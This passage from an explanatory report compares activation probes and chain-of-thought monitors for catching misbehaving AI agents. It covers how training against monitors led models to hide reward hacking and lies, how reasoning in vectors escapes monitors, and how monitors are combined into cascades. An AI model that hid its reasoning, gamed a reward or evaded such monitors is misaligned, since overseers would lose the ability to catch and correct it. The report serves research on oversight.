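If the model now does the same work in fewer steps, the result may appear earlier in its activations. Boppana and colleagues' probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions before it had written anything, but on hard science questions their predictions improved only as the reasoning went on. A more capable model might work out the answers to the science questions before writing anything too, and a probe on the prompt could then predict them. A CoT monitor would lose evidence in this case, while the probe might lose little.

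Neither method can detect reasoning that the model no longer does. For example, an agent that once considered whether it was allowed to delete a file may learn to delete it without considering permission. Its activations would still represent the command and its likely effects, but perhaps no doubt about permission. A probe trained to detect knowing rule-breaking could then miss the deletion, and a monitor that checks only actions might have the best chance of catching it.

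Shorter reasoning can also fall outside a probe's training distribution. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning. A probe trained on full sentences might score such text quite differently, and its old threshold could fail. Retraining would help if the developer can still label the examples. Labeling remains easy when the label comes from a test result, but becomes harder when a person has to infer the model's motive from its reasoning.

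Probes that get most of their evidence from outside the written reasoning should be less affected. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors, for example, rely on a follow-up question about what the agent has just done. The model must still represent the true answer when it processes the question, but it doesn't need to have written out its reasoning beforehand.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some designs let a model continue its reasoning without producing words. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses one called recurrent depth. In this design, also called a looped transformer, the network passes its vectors through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. The extra passes add steps of computation, but their intermediate results never appear in the chain of thought.

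OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the first press report on this had caused undue alarm, because the company had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI researchers believe Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because of its architecture. Outsiders can't easily check this, since the greater capability and the new architecture arrived in the same model.

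These loops produce no text for a CoT monitor to read, but they give a probe more vectors to examine. An 80-layer network that ran all its layers four times for each token would produce 320 vectors per token instead of 80. But a direction that indicates deception on the first pass might mean something else on the fourth, so developers may need to train and test probes on each pass separately. They would also have no written passage to check an alarm against. A natural language autoencoder could translate the vectors into text, but it might add false details, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with ordinary activations.

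In the most extreme case, a model would do all its reasoning in vectors and write only its actions and answers. The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant. Taylor and colleagues also warn that future systems could store their memories as vectors, which would leave no readable notes between sessions either. Monitoring actions alone would still provide a minimum level of oversight, but mainly for tasks where the harmful action is obviously incriminating.

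## What happens when a monitor's verdict is used in training?

A developer whose monitor catches an agent cheating may want to train the cheating out by lowering the agent's reward whenever the monitor is suspicious. A simple version of this reward is

reward = R − λP,

where R is 1 if the agent passes the task's tests and 0 if it fails, P is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

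Suppose λ is 1. An honest solution that passes the tests with a suspicion score of 0.05 earns 0.95. Open cheating also passes, but with a score of 0.95 it earns only 0.05. Hidden cheating, which leaves no evidence that the monitor recognises, earns 0.90 if its score is 0.1. Honest work therefore earns the most on problems the agent can solve. On problems it can't solve, an honest attempt earns −0.05, and hidden cheating earns the most. The penalty shrinks whether the agent stops cheating or the evidence disappears, and the reward can't be used to distinguish the two.

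A chain of thought can become less informative even when training doesn't penalise what a monitor finds, for example when a developer rewards brevity. Adding that penalty gives the model a direct incentive to remove the evidence the monitor relies on.

### Penalising what the chain of thought reveals

In an early demonstration, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on coding tasks where it could make the tests pass without writing the code they were meant to check (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A CoT monitor read the model's reasoning, and the training penalised any that indicated a plan to cheat. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its chain of thought. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours some training of this kind but cites the experiment as evidence of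 the danger.

Anwar and colleagues produced the same failure in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it to pass visible tests on short programming problems while evading a CoT monitor, and used hidden tests to check which solutions were genuine. In the version they studied further, 86.3% of responses were hacks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. They chose this version because it concealed its cheating, so the figures show how bad the failure can get but not how often training leads to it.

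They then trained the model further with their reward for informative reasoning, which uses no monitor. The hack rate fell to 26.6%, the monitor's recall rose to 37.4%, and the share of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Undetected hacks fell from about 851 to 167 per 1,000 responses. The damage was partly reversible, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Without the penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, recall reached 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of honest responses and only 20.7% of solutions were correct.

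Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward removes one source of pressure to conceal, but a model can still learn to make its reasoning less informative. Anwar and colleagues' customer-support model, which follows a recipe by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), was trained on documents that described a CoT monitor and said the model could be shut down if the monitor detected plans to conceal defects. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model's strategy still became harder to read. Anwar and colleagues also cite evidence that training on outputs alone can lead to obfuscated reasoning that carries over to new tasks.

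Developers can also apply the pressure by mistake, for example by giving the whole transcript to a program that should grade only the final answer. The grade may then depend partly on the reasoning. The harm should depend on what the grader responds to. A grader that only compares the final answer with a solution may ignore the reasoning, but one that marks down signs of cheating would act much like a deliberate penalty.

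According to Yan and Hewitt, reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward for the chain of thought conflicts with the reward for the output, as it does when the tests reward cheating and the monitor penalises writing about it. A reward for clear prose needn't create this conflict, since an agent can earn it whether or not it cheats. A developer could also reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts brought only limited and inconsistent gains. One possible reason is that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning.

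### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when a probe influences the reward. They imagined a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer deceptive answers because they don't notice the deception, and expensive reviewers, who recognise it and prefer the truth. A probe checks every answer and sends suspected lies to the expensive reviewers.

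Cundy and Gleave's dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance director asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. They simulated the reviewers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

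If every lie had the same chance t of being caught, the average reward for lying would be

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Lying and telling the truth earn the same expected reward when the probe catches one third of lies, so even a mediocre probe should make honesty the better policy. In the experiment, however, models trained with reinforcement learning gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the probe caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. The calculation fails because some lies are more likely to be caught than others, and training can favour the lies the probe misses.

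The outcome also depended on how the model learned. In on-policy training, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores, so it gets feedback on its own attempts to deceive. In off-policy training, it learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Cundy and Gleave think this makes it much harder for the model to discover which lies escape detection. Three of their models illustrate the difference:

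| Training | Recall of the probe used in training | Final model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Across realistic levels of recall, off-policy training kept deception below 25%.

The third condition was KL regularisation, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. When the probe's recall was around 70%, increasing this penalty in on-policy training brought the rate of deception towards zero. When the penalty was very weak, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. When recall was around 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. In off-policy training, it made no significant difference.

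Cundy and Gleave therefore consider such training safest with a recall above 90%, off-policy learning, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. These conditions are hard to meet. In their data, a recall of about 91% came with a false-positive rate of 1%, and lowering that rate to 0.1% reduced recall to about 68%. A company that wants fewer false positives to save money on reviewers could thus push the probe into the range where deception dominated. Cundy and Gleave add that developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak regularisation, and that off-policy methods usually produce less capable models.

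Even 90% recall may be hard to establish outside an experiment like this one, where a lie was an answer that the conversation directly contradicted and the training and test examples came from the same distribution. Von Klinski and colleagues examined eight detectors, and each failed at least one simple test of whether it was tracking lies. The probe might work better on larger models, but those models might also need fewer examples to learn what it misses. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size across three models of up to 8 billion parameters.

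*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tests whether a probe still works after a developer has trained against it. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses preserved the probe's ability to detect toxicity, while ordinary fine-tuning on examples showed no such advantage. Using several probes at once helped only slightly. Cundy and Gleave found the same off-policy preference method safer, so the two results are consistent. But toxic language is easy to recognise in the output, and the paper leaves deception and reward hacking to future work.

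FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave work, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that lie detectors could help developers train honest models if the detectors withstood optimisation pressure, but that "the research is not there yet".

### Does a probe withstand the pressure better?

The CoT and probe results above come from different models, tasks and training methods, so comparing their numbers directly would mislead. In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research used both kinds of monitor in the same coding environment. They took the environment and much of the method from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained models against deception probes. The reward has the form given at the start of this section, and the probe score comes from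 asking the model a follow-up question about whether it cheated.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by hard-coding the expected result. Without cheating, its score levelled off at around 60%, so cheating offered a clear gain. In each run, the researchers added a penalty from one monitor to the reward and tracked the others. The monitors were two linear probes and two language models, a weaker one with an initial AUROC of 90% and a stronger one with 99%. Each language model had one version that read only the output and another that also read the chain of thought.

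The model rarely evaded the stronger language-model monitor. It evaded the weaker one more easily, and what it learned against the version that read only the output also worked against the version that read the reasoning. The monitor's accuracy seems to have mattered more than whether it read text or activations. The team repeated the training a few dozen times, but with only one model in one environment, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. The results provide no good evidence that probes are inherently more robust than monitors that read text.

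In both this experiment and Cundy and Gleave's, the probe was also partly protected because it read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's internal representations could affect the score only by changing what it wrote. A probe normally reads the activations of the model it monitors. Training can change how that model represents deception, so the probe might fail even if the text stayed the same.

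Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model avoids this problem, but the developer then has to run a second network, which removes much of the computation that a probe saves. The copy also recomputes activations from the text, so the probe, like a text monitor, depends on evidence in the text and could miss a suspicion or motive that exists only in the trained model.

### Keep every monitor out of the reward?

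The case for a strict rule against training on a monitor's verdict is that developers need the monitor to find out when the model is misbehaving. For this reason, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on a model's reasoning or internals "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, similarly argued in 2022 that penalising thoughts a detector classes as bad pushes the model partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

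In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott illustrates the value of keeping a detector out of training. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, but only 10% of them produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and training can easily produce models that fool the test, nearly all of them pass, and a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

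The example's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the test is easy to fool. Cundy and Gleave's result with a 95% recall probe shows that training with a sufficiently accurate detector can produce mostly honest models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for the behaviour developers want. Model internals might be especially useful for properties that are hard to specify from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it thought someone was watching.

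Nanda is optimistic mainly because training tends to find the easiest way to earn the reward. A detector doesn't have to be impossible to fool if behaving honestly is easier than fooling it. In the example at the start of this section, honesty is easier on the problems the agent can solve, and making the other problems solvable would help more than a stronger penalty.

Nanda thinks a developer who trains a model against a single frozen probe could probably train a new probe that works afterwards. He is more worried about developers who retrain the probe every hundred steps or so. Each new probe would find whatever representation of deception remained, and training would then push against that one too, until probes might no longer work on the model. He presents these as intuitions that researchers still need to test. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the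 independent check its defenders want to protect, and says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

A commenter on the post replies that the order in which a developer uses the signals matters. A developer who penalises only bad behaviour in training can still look for hidden motives in the chain of thought and then in the activations, but if training penalises the activations directly and the bad behaviour stops, there may be nothing further to check. Nanda answers that internals offer many signals, so a nonlinear probe might still work where a linear one has failed. The commenter also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, which makes Nanda's call for more research less reassuring.

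Refusing to train on an alarm also has drawbacks. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* points out that a developer who knows a model is misaligned and leaves it unchanged learns little more from it and may be running an unsafe system. But the developer can respond without penalizing the model. If an agent cheats by exploiting a faulty test, repairing the test removes the reward for cheating, whether or not the monitor would have noticed it. Discarding flagged examples from the training data is also milder than a penalty, although the hacks that remain are still the ones the monitor missed.

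### Holding one signal back

A compromise is to train with one signal and reserve the other for auditing. For example, a developer could use a language model to read the agent's outputs during training, and run a probe only on the finished model. In MacDermott's example, if a second test has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. If the second test passes exactly the same misaligned models as the first, the chance remains 50%.

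The Aether experiments suggest that training can make the mistakes of different monitors overlap. Training against the weaker language models seemed to degrade the probes, and training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors quite strongly. But training against the stronger language model seemed to make most of the other monitors better at recognising hacks. The team couldn't have predicted whether a penalty from one kind of monitor would help or harm the other.

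In the worst case the team describes, the reward included a penalty from the weaker language model, which read both the reasoning and the output. After this training, the probes could not distinguish hacks from honest solutions. The stronger language model was not used in training, but its AUROC on the same material fell from 99.6% to 81.0%. It still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it rated honest solutions as more suspicious than before.

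A held-back monitor can also miss misbehaviour that it can still tell apart from honest work. Suppose that before training it gives hacks an average score of 0.9 and honest work 0.1, and that it raises an alarm above 0.6. If the averages after training are 0.5 and 0.05, most hacks score below the threshold, but a new threshold of 0.3 could still catch them. The Aether results suggest that scores shift in this way more often than monitors lose their ability to distinguish the two. Cundy and Gleave saw something similar even in the probe they had used for training. Many of one deceptive model's lies scored below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

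Choosing a new threshold requires fresh cases whose true labels the developer knows, such as code that has gone through hidden tests. Without them, a lower average suspicion score could mean that the model has improved or that the monitor has got worse. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes a check of this kind. The experimenters trained the model using a linear probe that detects whether a hint influenced its answer, then also measured the result with a separate behavioural test to make sure the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the probe.

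Checking the held-back monitor several times during training would help, because the Aether team found that monitors usually degrade gradually. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes that monitor's checks, the monitor's verdict is helping to select the model. Stopping a run after a bad result applies much less optimisation pressure than penalising every response, but after enough restarts the developer may end up with a model that happens to fool the monitor.

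## How can the two signals be combined, and how much does that add?

A developer who runs a probe and a CoT monitor on the same agent gets two scores for each step and needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Suppose the agent takes 1,000,000 steps a day, 100 of which are harmful, and that the probe and the CoT monitor both have 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Either one alone would catch 80 harmful steps a day and raise 9,999 false alarms.

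### Flagging a step if either monitor fires

If the monitors' errors are independent, both miss a harmful step 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Flagging a step whenever either monitor fires then catches 96 of the 100 harmful steps. If both monitors miss the same 20 steps, the rule still catches only 80, and the second monitor has added nothing. In general,

combined recall = r + (1 − r) × q,

where r is the first monitor's recall and q is the share of its misses that the second monitor catches. If q is 30%, for example, the combined recall is 86%. A developer who wants to know what a probe would add therefore has to measure it on the cases the CoT monitor misses, since the probe's overall recall doesn't settle the question.

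It is optimistic to assume that the two monitors miss cases independently, because some misbehaviour is hard for any monitor to spot. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that the better text monitors in a pool of 24 agreed with each other more, and that combining them helped less. Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that a probe and a CoT monitor also share some evidence, since both improved once the reasoning became more informative.

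Flagging a step when either monitor does also increases false alarms. If the monitors' errors are independent, at least one wrongly flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless steps, or about 19,900 a day. The developer catches 16 more harmful steps but has to deal with about 9,900 more false alarms. Part of that gain comes from flagging more steps, which a single monitor with a lower threshold would also do. A fair test keeps the total false alarm rate at 1%, for example by setting each monitor's rate to about 0.5%.

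The burden of false alarms looks heavier if people review whole tasks. Suppose each task has 20 steps and errors on different steps are independent. A single monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step then raises at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰), and the "either" rule does in 33%. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a single monitor with a 5% rate per step would raise one in 64% of harmless tasks. That percentage would be lower if the false alarms clustered in a few tasks.

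A developer can also require both monitors to flag a step. If their errors are independent, this catches only 64 harmful steps but cuts false alarms to about 100. That might suit an automatic response such as halting the agent, where each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

### Averaging the scores

The "either" rule ignores how suspicious each monitor was. Two scores just below their thresholds produce no alarm, although together they may be stronger evidence than one score just above. Averaging uses this information, once the developer has put the scores on a common scale:

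z = α × z_probe + (1 − α) × z_CoT,

where α is the weight on the probe.

Suppose each monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless steps and 3.17 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate of the example. If the errors are independent, averaging the two scores keeps the same centres but reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, because random errors partly cancel. The threshold can then fall to 1.64 without raising the false-positive rate, and recall rises to 98%. A step that scores 1.8 on one monitor and 1.9 on the other is now flagged, though neither monitor would have flagged it alone. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, recall is 91%, and if they are identical, it stays at 80%.

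Averaging can miss disguised reasoning. If the probe gives a step a score of 4 but the chain of thought looks so innocent that the CoT monitor gives it −1, the average is 1.5, which is too low to raise an alarm. The "either" rule would have flagged the step. A developer could use the average for ordinary cases and also raise an alarm whenever the probe's score alone passes a separate, high threshold.

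### Running a cascade

The "either" rule and averaging don't save any money, because both monitors have to score every step. A cascade runs the cheaper probe on every step and sends only the steps it flags to the CoT monitor. The probe's threshold can be low, since a false positive at this stage only triggers a second check.

Suppose a lower threshold gives the probe 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It then passes 95 harmful steps and 99,990 harmless ones to the CoT monitor, about 100,000 in total. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the CoT monitor, with the same 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate as before, catches 76 of the harmful steps and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Compared with running the CoT monitor on every step, this catches four fewer harmful steps but cuts both the number of steps the CoT monitor reads and the number of false alarms by about 90%.

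| Rule | Harmful steps caught | False alarms | Steps the CoT monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT monitor alone | 80 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |
| Either fires | 96 | about 19,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Average of the scores | 98 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |
| Both must fire | 64 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Cascade | 76 | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

Every row for a combined rule assumes that the probe and the CoT monitor make independent errors. Requiring both to fire is a cascade with a strict first stage, because the CoT monitor needs to read only what the probe has flagged.

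Shared errors affect a cascade differently. The cascade catches 80 harmful steps if the CoT monitor would also have missed the five that the probe misses, and 75 if it would have caught all five. Shared misses therefore do little damage to recall. Shared false alarms are a bigger problem, because the cascade could raise as many as 9,999 of them if both monitors flag the same harmless work, such as legitimate security testing.

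Because the probe filters out most harmless steps, the developer can use a more sensitive CoT monitor. The monitor could wrongly flag 10% of the harmless steps it receives and still produce about 10,000 false alarms, as many as when it ran alone with a 1% false positive rate. No setting of the monitor can raise the cascade's recall above the probe's 95%.

That ceiling holds only for the kinds of misbehaviour the probe was built to detect, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers may overlook important ones. A CoT monitor might recognise these, but in a cascade it only receives the steps that the probe flags. Young's three-tier proposal avoids this problem by checking the text before the activations, but it gives up most of the savings.

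Sending the CoT monitor a random sample of the unflagged steps partly remedies this. In the example, the probe misses five harmful steps a day. A 5% sample contains 0.25 of them on average, and the CoT monitor catches 0.2, or one every five days. Each day, the monitor also reads about 45,000 more steps and raises about 450 more false alarms.

The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many harmful steps the probe misses. Over 100 days, the CoT monitor should find about 20 harmful steps in it. Dividing by the 5% sampling rate and then by the monitor's 80% recall gives an estimate of 500 missed steps, with a standard error of about 22%. If the estimate rises after a model update, the developer has a reason to retrain the probe. The estimate is too low if the CoT monitor has lower recall on the steps the probe misses, and it excludes harmful steps that neither monitor can recognise.

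### Treating disagreement as a warning

When the two monitors disagree, which one fired can suggest why. If only the probe fires, the chain of thought may be leaving something out. If only the CoT monitor fires, the agent may be doing something the probe wasn't trained to detect, such as openly describing a harmful act when the probe detects only lies. Either result can also be a false alarm.

When only one monitor flags a single step, the alarm is usually false. With independent errors at the original thresholds, exactly one monitor flags 32 harmful steps and about 19,800 harmless ones, or about 600 false alarms for each real one. Both monitors flag 64 harmful steps and about 100 harmless ones, so 39% of the joint alarms are real.

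Disagreement between the monitors is more useful as a trend. In the example, the probe flags about 9,900 steps a day that the chain-of-thought monitor does not. If that number doubled after an update, the new model's chain of thought might be revealing less, or its activations might have changed so that the old threshold no longer fits. The developer could tell these apart by running both monitors on test cases with known labels. But if an update leaves both monitors with less evidence, both may flag fewer steps, and the rate of disagreement could stay flat or fall.

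### What activations have added to text monitors

In 2025, Parrack and colleagues asked how much access to activations adds to a monitor that already reads the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite their work among comparisons in which probes matched or outperformed text monitors. But a probe's performance against a text monitor doesn't determine how much is gained by combining them. If the probe catches everything the text monitor catches, the developer could switch to the probe, and combining the two would add nothing. A probe that does worse overall can still add a lot if it catches cases the text monitor misses.

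Gao tested probes combined with text classifiers in four settings, though the classifiers did not read a chain of thought. The clearest gain came on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. With thresholds set to keep false positives below 5%, a classifier based on the words in the conversation caught 38% of the high-stakes cases, a probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. All three had false-positive rates below 1% on the test data. The combination's gain over the text classifier alone was 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). When Gao allowed 10% false positives, the gain shrank to 8 points and its confidence interval included zero.

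A text classifier that only counts words is easy to improve on. In the second setting, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, the text classifier also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. At the 5% limit, it caught 61% of refusals and the probe caught 72%. The combination also caught 72%, so adding the text classifier to the probe gained nothing at that limit.

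The third setting, unlike the first two, involved an agent. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. The monitors had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether it would follow those instructions. Gao ran each case ten times and counted an alarm if any run triggered one. At the 5% false-alarm limit, the text classifier caught 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once, and the combination caught 1. At the 10% limit, they made identical decisions on those cases, and both raised false alarms in 20% of the cases that contained a safe run, twice the intended rate.

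In the fourth setting, an agent working in a web browser, Gao had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set a threshold. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false-positive rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because a monitor with a rate of exactly 5% has a 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% chance of flagging none of them. By the same formula, the 1% rate in the worked example would require 299 cases. Both agent tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model and few cases, so they are weak evidence that activations add nothing for agents. They do show that a gain on single requests can disappear when the model acts as an agent.

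Few studies published by October 2026 combine a probe with a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought (CoT). *The Agent Knew* (2026) comes close. Its design includes a test of whether activations and text together predict an agent's misbehaviour better than text alone. Its results for the separate signals show that the choice of text monitor matters. On 959 new episodes, 65 of which contained a lie, a group of detectors that read activations scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A CoT monitor working from instructions scored 0.68. A text classifier trained on the study's own labels scored 0.82, and the difference between that and the activation detectors could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the instructed monitor therefore came with training on labelled examples, whether the detectors read text or activations.

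The better signal also varied by model. In the study's development data, activations scored 0.82 for GPT-OSS, compared with 0.79 for trained text classifiers, while for Gemma 4 text scored 0.90 and activations 0.84. The variation is a reason to try combining the signals, but it doesn't show how often one catches what the other misses.

Sometimes the two signals overlap nearly completely. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's analysis of a piece of code contained certain key steps of security reasoning. The probes reached AUROCs between 84% and 98%, and text classifiers that read the same passages did about equally well. This is unsurprising, since the steps were written in the text. A developer would gain little by adding a probe for a property of that kind.

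Much of the remaining benefit may not depend on the activations the agent had while it acted. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors had access to the original activations. Others read activations that the same model produced from the transcript after the experimenters had paraphrased it, reformatted it or put a new system prompt before it.

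Monitors with the original activations beat the strongest alternative in every setting, but by at most 1.4 percentage points of AUROC. The advantage was larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues switched off the chain of thought and limited each answer to one token, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning. Still, it suggests that part of a probe's benefit comes from learning to use the model's understanding of the transcript, which a developer could also get by running the transcript through the model again.

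For agents that sabotage tasks, the best evidence for adding a probe is indirect. In simulated sabotage tests with the largest Qwen3.5 model, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than an action-only monitor did, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe must have caught many steps that the action-only monitor missed, so flagging a step when either one did would have raised recall substantially, with some extra false alarms. A CoT monitor might have caught many of the same steps, but the study didn't include one. It also leaves open how best to use probes in a larger monitoring system.

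### Anthropic's cascade against dangerous requests

The most thoroughly tested combinations detect misuse, where a user tries to get dangerous help from a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic combined a probe with a text classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The text classifier is Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned to read the user's request together with the model's response.

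A linear probe reads the activations of the protected model as it writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system calls the text classifier and calculates

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

This is a cascade whose second stage takes a weighted average of the two scores. For example, if the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the text classifier gives it −1, the result is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.65. A negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score, but it doesn't automatically do so.

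Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. Averaging the scores of a probe and the text classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone, whereas pairing the text classifier with a second, smaller one helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This is the best direct evidence that a probe can add information that a second text classifier does not. The team chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

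In December 2025, Anthropic ran the finished system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those refusals would presumably have been correct, so the false alarm rate was probably lower. The system used about 40 times less computation than running a text classifier on everything, and about 8 times less than an earlier cascade of two text classifiers, which had refused slightly less traffic (0.036%).

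The detection figures are less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness, defined as a way to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the cascade of two text classifiers. At that rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one isn't clear evidence of improvement. The trial still shows that the probe cut costs sharply without an obvious loss of protection.

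### Google DeepMind's cascade for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. In Anthropic's system, the language model instead checks everything the probe scores as suspicious.

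The team's chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified prompts from written instructions, had different strengths:

| Test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack prompts with very long contexts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
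| Conversations that turn malicious missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |

Both also missed some prompts written specifically to get past them. Kramár and colleagues compared whole systems using a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Because cost depends on prompt length, a saving that large is possible even when 8% of prompts go to Flash, if most of those prompts are short.

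Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the cascade worse, because Flash's answer then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. The cost saving is much larger than any plausible measurement error. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the team used the test data to pick the best point on the curve. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini that were informed by this work.

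### Why a misaligned agent may be harder to catch

The text monitor in both misuse cascades reads a request or an exchange, not an agent's private reasoning, so the results don't show how a probe's errors relate to those of a chain-of-thought monitor. If the reasoning leaves out a motive that the activations represent, adding a probe could help more than it does against misuse. But both monitors could miss a motive that the agent barely considers, and recall would then fall short of the 96% in the worked example.

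Misuse is also much easier to label than an agent's motives. Experts can usually judge from the text whether a request is for help with an attack, and a developer can generate thousands of training examples from a written policy. To study harmful motives, developers can train model organisms that misbehave on purpose, but a probe that works on them may not detect an agent that developed a harmful goal in some other way.

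An agent monitor also has to catch a broader range of behavior than a misuse classifier. The classifier covers a defined subject such as chemical weapons, while an agent can lie, sabotage code, misuse its permissions or quietly do poor work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a standard deception probe had an AUROC of 37% on one set of false statements, which is worse than chance, and sometimes flagged completely honest responses. If such a probe were the first stage of a cascade, most of the lies would never reach the CoT monitor.

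In misuse, the network processes the dangerous content while the probe is reading its activations, but an agent's harmful goal may be inactive when the probe reads them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the model was serving a business customer, their probe caught 94% of these false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the same model was serving a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in that role, in which case the probe was right not to flag most of the denials. A developer who tested the model only as a free user would still have learned nothing about the danger.

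## What do monitoring stacks for AI agents look like in practice?

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cascades look for dangerous requests from users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a cascade that looks for misbehaviour by agents and is meant to let people step in before an incident escalates. It is a monitoring stack, a series of checks in which each layer examines the cases that the layer below has passed on.

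### From a probe score to a person

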